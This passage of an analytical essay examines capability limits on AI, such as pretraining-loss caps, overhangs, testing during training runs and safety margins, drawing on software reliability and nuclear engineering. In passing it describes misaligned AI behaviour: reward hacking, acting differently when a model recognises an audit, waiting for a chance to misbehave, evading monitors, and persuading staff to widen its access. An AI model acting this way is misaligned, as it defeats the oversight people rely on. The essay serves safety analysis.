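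Pachocki's third caveat is that loss doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. His last is that nobody knows how low loss can go. A fall from 0.70 to 0.675 removes about 6% of the remaining reducible loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.30, but half of it if the lowest is 0.65. Limits spaced evenly in loss could therefore allow larger and larger steps in ability as models approach the minimum.

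The milestone must be defined as carefully as the limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company eight days later, also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposes that developers demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but until someone specifies which safeguards are sufficient, a developer could pass a threshold whenever it liked. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

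### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan values loss as a research tool but has three objections to using it to set a limit. The first expands on Pachocki's own caveat about later training. According to Faisal, Kaplan wrote that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, and a limit needs an upper bound. A cap of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

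A cap could at most halve the speed of progress if Ivanov's estimate of progress at a fixed loss, made for open-weight models, also holds for the leading closed models. The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 75% of the original speed. The slowdown would be smaller if developers put more effort into later training.

The second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse while losing almost nothing. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples, such as changing how the size of training updates shrinks near the end of pretraining, or adding a training objective other than predicting the next token. Neither has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To get a lower score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors could more easily catch a lie.

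Manheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives, though he agrees that sabotaging it on a known dataset would be easy. Auditors could look for sabotage by reading the training code and data. They would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective for good technical reasons and raised its loss as a side effect.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap could make training more dangerous. Companies might take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning, perhaps moving some next-token prediction into that stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. A scoring mistake in just one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what its developers want, and more training strengthens that tendency.

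As evidence that stronger pretraining is safer, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through later training together. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the models with stronger pretraining did better:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, and it is weak evidence. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. Stronger pretraining also makes oversight harder. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that monitor models will improve too, and he considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater risk. He may be right, but four scores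 from one company are not enough evidence to settle the question.

He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people are still involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports figures on AI's share of the company's research, the company's oversight of AI agents, and its allocation of compute. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the measures on unreleased models.

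These measures are closer to what people worry about, but most of them are available only later. A developer can check loss during pretraining and stop the run, but it can take a final capability score only once the model exists. If the model has gained too much, the large step has already happened, though the developer can still refuse to use the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar step, in which companies would keep a new frontier model out of AI research for some days after training. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

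### What builds up behind a limit

A limit on models doesn't stop people from learning how to build better ones. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examined a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. Researchers could keep finding better algorithms during that time without using them in a frontier model. A company that broke the limit, or waited for it to end, could then apply all of them in one run and might return almost to the path it would have followed without a limit. Someone could also steal the algorithms and use them sooner.

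Ivanov's figures give a rough idea of the size of such an overhang. Suppose that without a limit, the best models gain 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that with loss held fixed they gain 6.9. Suppose also that research on pretraining continues at full speed:

| Points gained since the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | First model after the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
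| No limit | 13.3 | 26.6 | – |
| Loss limit for two years | 6.9 | 13.8 | 26.6 |

The first model trained after the limit ends gains 12.8 points over its predecessor, or about two and a half doublings of the time horizon by Epoch AI's rough conversion. The limit was meant to keep steps small, but it would have produced a larger step than developers might otherwise have taken. The true gain could well be lower, since researchers can't be sure that an algorithm works at full scale without a full-scale run. OpenAI may have released such an overhang in 2026, if gw is right that two years of unused pretraining research caused the sudden bend in its loss.

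Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI down creates some kind of overhang. They modelled how capability would develop under three kinds of limit:

| Limit | What builds up |
|---|---|
| A cap on the capability of new models | Better algorithms that nobody has used at full scale |
| Moving compute away from capabilities research | Compute that companies could move back |
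| A delay before companies deploy new models | Finished models that are more capable than those in use |

Larsen and colleagues' illustration of the first kind assumes a cap on all capabilities. Pachocki's version would leave a slightly smaller overhang, because post-training could continue and developers would use the gains as they made them. But Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn current pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably help build still smarter ones despite the cap on loss.

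They favour the proposal anyway, though they think other ways of slowing down would be better. Even a temporary limit would give people more time, and an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Governments or companies might also keep the limit in place or raise it gradually. In the two-year example, raising the limit in six stages would divide the 12.8 points into steps of about 2, if ability rose evenly as loss fell and everyone complied with each stage. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst gaming, and think an imperfect first standard would be easier to improve than none.

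They would also limit research into better pretraining algorithms, which would reduce the overhang at its source, and want an independent party to judge whether companies comply. They think a lasting slowdown would need limits on more than loss. A research limit seems much harder to enforce than a limit on training runs, because small experiments and new ideas need little compute. Stein-Perlman also wants to restrict research rather than the capability of finished models, and prefers caps on compute, followed by deployment delays.

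### Testing during a training run

A developer can also keep the steps between tests small without limiting the final model. Hillebrandt suggests that a developer with a new algorithm or dataset first train with much less compute than the leading model used, then pause and test. If the small model is surprisingly good, a larger run may produce a jump in capability, and the developer could cancel it. During a large run, the developer would test more often as the model approached the level of the best existing one. Training would stop automatically if the trend in scores changed sharply or if the model looked likely, from early results, to go far past that level.

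Loss is easier to check throughout a training run than abilities are. Suppose pretraining takes 90 days at a steady pace, so total compute doubles between day 45 and day 90. Testing each time compute grows by 10% would require about seven tests in that period, and testing at every 1% would require about seventy. If a full set of tests takes three days and training waits for the results, the first schedule adds three weeks and the second adds seven months, during which expensive computers sit idle.

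The developer could instead test a saved copy while training continues, but the model will then have trained for three more days by the time the results arrive. A sensible compromise would be to run short automatic tests often, and full tests only occasionally or when a short test gives an odd result. Hillebrandt suggests using the best existing model to evaluate the new one, which would save staff time but make the result depend on the existing model's honesty and skill.

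A copy saved during pretraining has had no reinforcement learning, so it may do badly at tasks that the finished model will do easily. To estimate the finished model's ability, the developer would have to give each copy some post-training before testing it, which multiplies the compute required. Testing during reinforcement learning is probably more valuable, since the model can improve a lot at that stage while pretraining loss stays the same.

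### What a step limit guarantees

Suppose ability depends on the quantity under the limit, *x*, and on everything else, *m*, including algorithms, later training and tools. If each has a known Lipschitz bound, the gain from one model to the next satisfies

$$\text{gain in ability} \le L_x\,\Delta x + L_m\,\Delta m$$

A step limit restricts only Δ*x*. Suppose *x* is compute, the limit is one doubling, and a doubling contributes at most 10 points to the first term. A new training method that adds 12 points could bring the total to 22, and the developer would still have complied. Using loss instead of compute is an improvement because *x* then reflects better pretraining algorithms, but reinforcement learning and tools remain in *m*. Nobody has established a reliable upper bound for either *L*, so nobody can tell from the size of the permitted step how much ability can rise.

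A well-enforced limit can guarantee a stop before the next step in the quantity it controls. People can use the stop to test the current model and prepare, without knowing in advance which ability will appear. This works even if the ability arrives in a true jump. Suppose a model learns to break into secure networks as its loss falls from 0.71 to 0.70. A limit at 0.70 requires the developer to stop just after that jump instead of continuing to 0.65, though it doesn't make the jump any smaller. The stop comes soon enough only if the tests find the new ability and the model has had no chance to use it first.

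## Safety arguments that hold after a jump

Stopping to test a new model helps only if we can infer something from the tests about untested cases. For decades, software engineers have had to work without assuming that untested cases resemble nearby tested ones. Nuclear engineers can rely on smooth physical laws, but they also plan for conditions where a small change has a very large effect.

### Software has no working range

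In 1983, President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The computer scientist David Parnas joined a Pentagon panel on the software for this defence, but resigned in June 1985 because he thought nobody could ever trust that software. His paper *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) begins with a general difference between software and older kinds of engineering.

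Continuous functions describe most bridges, engines and analogue circuits. Parnas wrote that such systems contain "no hidden surprises", because small changes in their inputs cause correspondingly small changes in their outputs. Strictly, this requires a bounded slope as well as continuity. If engineers keep every part within its normal working range, they can rely on mathematics to predict how the system behaves between the points they test.

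A program moves among a huge number of separate states, and changing one digit can send it down a different path. Engineers can test every state of a machine that has only a few, and they can trust a computer chip because it consists largely of copies of small circuits that they have tested fully. Software is rarely repetitive in this way, and Parnas did not expect better technology to remove the difference. A language model's internal numbers mostly vary continuously, but the tokens it reads and writes are separate items, as are the programs it runs.

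Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software engineers also can't rely on overload tests. A bridge that holds twice the expected traffic will hold normal traffic, because weight is a known stress and more of it is worse. Software usually fails on a particular combination of events that nobody thought of, so passing a harder test doesn't show that it will pass an easier one.

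### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures come at random at some constant rate, and that the observer starts with no idea what the rate is. The probability that the program runs for another *t* hours without failing is then

$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. A failure-free run of any length gives only even odds of another run as long. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testers would have to run the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure to have even odds of another billion.

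Prior knowledge can help, but nearly all the confidence has to come from it. In a simple version of the model, each hour without failure adds one hour to the median time until the first failure. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the median is a million hours must have believed it was 999,000 hours before testing began.

A developer's good record is weak evidence that its next model will be safe. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we initially considered every success rate equally likely, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a company that has released ten models without a disaster, that is 11/12, or about an 8% chance of disaster with the eleventh. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for models that are obviously weak, since we know more about them than their record. But it also assumes that the eleventh model resembles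 the first ten, which may be badly wrong after a jump in ability.

Random testing can bound a system's failure rate without assuming smoothness. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of uses, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row is about 5%. After 3,000 passes in a row, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, the bound after *n* passes in a row is about 3/*n*. It holds however erratically the system behaves between similar inputs, because it relies on random sampling rather than on similar inputs giving similar results.

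Using the bound for strict requirements takes a lot of testing, since showing a failure rate below one in a million requires 3 million passes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends this kind of testing but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

The tests must also be a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and a new ability can suddenly change a model's use as much as a move between sites would. Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 requests drawn at random from last month's traffic, and it handles them all safely. Someone then publishes software that lets the model break into computer networks. Soon 2% of requests ask for this, and the model complies with a tenth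 of them. It now fails on at least one request in 500, twice the rate the developer had ruled out, although the model hasn't changed and the developer made no mistake in the test.

The bound also doesn't limit how much harm each failure does. A model that wrongly writes malware once in 2,000 requests may do little damage while its malware doesn't work. If the model becomes good at programming, each failure can do far more harm even if the failure rate stays the same.

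### Cliff edges in nuclear safety

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the term "cliff-edge effect" for cases where a small deviation in a parameter abruptly moves a nuclear plant from one condition to another, with severely abnormal results. Its 2022 safety glossary extends the definition to any facility. The definition covers both true jumps and steep but continuous changes, which makes sense because either would be equally serious for the plant's operators.

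In a flood, for example, water that stops just below the top of a sea wall may do no damage, while slightly higher water can reach the pumps, generators and electrical switches together. In a 2016 guide to applying its design requirements, the agency notes that cliff edges are more likely when one parameter can disable many systems at once. The term "cliff edge" came into heavy use after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

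The agency's design standard, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), requires designers to be conservative enough that a small deviation doesn't lead to a cliff edge. The safety analysis must allow for uncertainty and show that the margins are adequate. The equipment that provides the last protection against a large release of radiation must have a margin even against natural hazards worse than those the plant was designed for.

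Designers create margins by calculating with unfavourable assumptions. For the accidents that a plant's safety systems must handle, they assume the worst starting conditions, poor equipment performance and the most harmful single failure. For earthquakes, countries with low to medium seismic activity typically check that a shock 50% stronger than the design earthquake would not damage the reactor core. The right margin also depends on how much warning people would get, and even a very short warning is valuable because shutting down a reactor takes very little time.

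Designers don't always have to find a plant's failure point. A plant that survives 1.5 times the design earthquake has a margin of at least 50%, whether it would fail at 1.6 times or at 3. The IAEA describes two options for equipment that serves as the last line of protection. Designers can build it for a larger event from the start, or they can show by realistic calculation that its failure point is out of reach. The second option does require estimating the failure point.

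AI developers can't copy the 50% rule directly. Ground shaking has natural units, and engineers can use physics to predict roughly what stronger shaking would do to a building. But nobody knows what 1.5 times a model's ability would mean, let alone what such a model could do.

Developers can test safeguards under harsher conditions than they expect. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes giving the red team, which tests safeguards by attacking them, more help than real attackers would have. The team might know exactly how the defences work, or face deliberately weakened ones. If the safeguards still hold, they have some margin, and nobody needs to know where they would break. This margin is against cleverer or better-informed attackers, though, and it is unclear how large a gain in the model's own ability it would cover.

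### Which arguments need a ceiling on ability

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. A jump in ability affects these arguments very differently.

An inability argument claims that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. To make this argument, developers list ways the model could cause one, design safer substitute tasks that require the same abilities, and show that the model fails them even after training on good examples. They must also argue that it will keep failing for as long as it is in use, and that they haven't missed a strategy that a user or the model might find.

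Clymer and colleagues consider inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working for very capable systems. They recommend showing a safety margin by testing easier versions of each task, because a model that can't complete even a simplified cyberattack seems far from completing a real one. This assumes models pass the easier versions some time before the hard one. One large jump in capability can use up the whole margin, so inability arguments are the first to fail.

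Google DeepMind published a detailed argument of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. DeepMind claimed that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the ability to act as stealthily as the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of the two. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on a three-month review of the argument by six outside reviewers.

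The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents happened without covert skill, because ordinary checks let a harmful change through. If this objection is right, a model could stay below DeepMind's ceiling on stealth and still be dangerous.

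The examples are less decisive than they look. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. DeepMind has elsewhere used "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity, and even the CrowdStrike failure falls far short of that. Still, the reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis behind DeepMind's claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people, and an argument that relies on a ceiling needs good evidence that the ceiling is set correctly.

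Control arguments rely on safeguards around the model. They also require a limit on the model's capabilities, though a higher one, because the model must be unable to defeat the safeguards.

In principle, trustworthiness arguments don't need a capability ceiling. They claim that the model is like a robber who could take the diamond but is firmly committed to obeying the law. The difficulty is showing that good behaviour in tests will continue in use, where unfamiliar situations or very rare inputs may make the model misbehave. A capable model might also behave well in tests while it waits for a better opportunity to misbehave. One way to rule this out is to show that the model lacks the abilities such a plan would need, but that argument depends on a capability ceiling again. Clymer and colleagues also discuss inspecting the model's reasoning or internal workings, but think strong versions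 of these arguments will probably need fundamental research advances.

A deference argument relies on the judgment of another AI system, much as the owner of a diamond might trust a security manager who says it is safe. This AI adviser must be honest and judge safety at least as well as people do. The argument doesn't limit how capable the judged system can be, but if that system suddenly becomes much more capable, the adviser may no longer understand it well enough to give a useful opinion.

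Clymer and colleagues expect that as AI improves, developers will rely first on inability arguments and last on deference arguments. So the arguments developers can make most easily today are the ones a jump in capabilities would break.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI safety cases depend too much on tests at release. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer might similarly change the training data to keep a model from learning about weapons. This criticism seems right, and evidence from design would make a safety case less dependent on final tests. That evidence would still be weaker than in aviation, because engineers can calculate much of an engine's behaviour from its design, and developers can't do this for a learned model.

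### Planning for an edge that nobody has found

A safety case can include the conditions that would invalidate it. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case asked for these because DeepMind, like its competitors, is working to give its models some of the abilities it argues they lack, such as situational awareness, which makes a model more useful. The reviewers also questioned how long the argument was supposed to hold. According to Gemini's model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will also stay below the dangerous level. This smoothness assumption needs a justification and an expiry date.

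Conditions are useful if somebody can observe them before harm occurs. For an inability argument about hacking, they might include the model passing any of the simplified attacks, a new tool raising its score by more than 10 points, or any further training. Clymer and colleagues would have outside auditors watch for such evidence and withdraw approval immediately if it appeared. Daily checks would not prevent a jump, but they would shorten the time during which people rely on an argument that is no longer true, from months to perhaps a day.

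Safeguards also last longer if one new ability can't defeat them all. Adding protections can achieve this less well than engineers often hope. Littlewood and Strigini explain that when several teams write programs for the same job, the programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, even if the teams never talk to each other.

Suppose each of two filters misses 1% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, only 1 harmful request in 10,000 gets past both. But suppose 1% of harmful requests are difficult, and each filter misses 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Each filter still misses about 1% overall, but 0.81% of harmful requests, or about 1 in 120, get past both, so the second filter adds very little.

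A jump in ability can make many requests difficult for safeguards to handle at once. Two programs that look for suspicious text may both fail when a model learns to write text that looks innocent. A rule that the model can't send money without a bank employee's approval fails for other reasons, such as the employee being careless or deceived. Parnas had seen software cope well with partial failures only under favourable conditions, including that engineers could predict the likely failures from experience and that the failures were independent. Engineers can't safely assume either condition for an ability that no earlier model had.

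Gradual release limits how much more a model is used before somebody notices a failure and responds, but it doesn't make the model less likely to fail. Suppose a model has handled 3,000 requests without failing, and its developer plans to reach 3 million by doubling total use ten times. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with requests in place of hours, each doubling has a 50% chance of producing the first failure. The chance of completing all ten without one is about 1 in 1,000, the same as if the developer had released the model to everybody at once.

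The company must therefore be able to respond. It can withdraw a model or restrict it to vetted users if it keeps control of the parameters, but not if it has published them or someone has stolen them. Gradual release also gives little protection against a model that behaves well until it has wide access.

After a jump, there may be no time to debate what to do, so it helps to decide beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Amazon, for example, says in its framework that if a model reaches a critical capability threshold, the company will not release it publicly without appropriate safeguards. Such promises address Conitzer's requirement that people stop when a test gives a warning, though a company can still break or rewrite them.

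Safety plans that tie safeguards to capability thresholds work best when models reach the thresholds one at a time. If a new model passes three at once, the safeguards for the highest may not exist yet. The most robust responses, such as switching the model off, need no preparation for the particular danger. Reactor operators can likewise shut a reactor down without knowing how large an earthquake will be.

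Few public safety cases combine these features. DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the clearest examples, and its reviewers praised DeepMind for acknowledging some of the ways the argument could be wrong. But they found no explanation of which observations would invalidate it, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

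### The cost of a wide margin

DeepMind's main objection to planning for arbitrary jumps is that wide enough safety margins would be "economically infeasible". In the hacking test with a danger level of 70 points, a developer could safely use models that score up to 60 if a model could gain at most 10 points before the next test. If it could gain 30, the limit would be 40. If it could gain 70, the developer could use only models that scored zero.

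This is a good objection to relying on margins alone, because no developer can both sell AI systems and leave room for every imaginable gain in ability. DeepMind instead relies on approximate continuity, which is reasonable to the extent that the evidence supports it. But a developer that does this should state how large a jump its safety case can tolerate. Other people can check and dispute a claim such as "at most 10 points before the next test".

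For larger jumps, developers can use protections whose drawbacks don't grow with the size of the jump. Keeping a model disconnected from a power station's controls means losing the useful work it could have done there, and that loss is the same whether the model later gains 10 points or 70. The protection can still fail if the model finds another route, such as persuading an employee to connect it, so developers still need to watch for new abilities.

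Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. If a plant needed protection that failed only once in 10 million demands, independent equipment had to supply the remaining factor of 1,000. A regulator could similarly limit how reliable an operator may assume an AI model to be, however well it does on tests. If no independent protection could make up the difference, the operator would have to give the model a less critical job.
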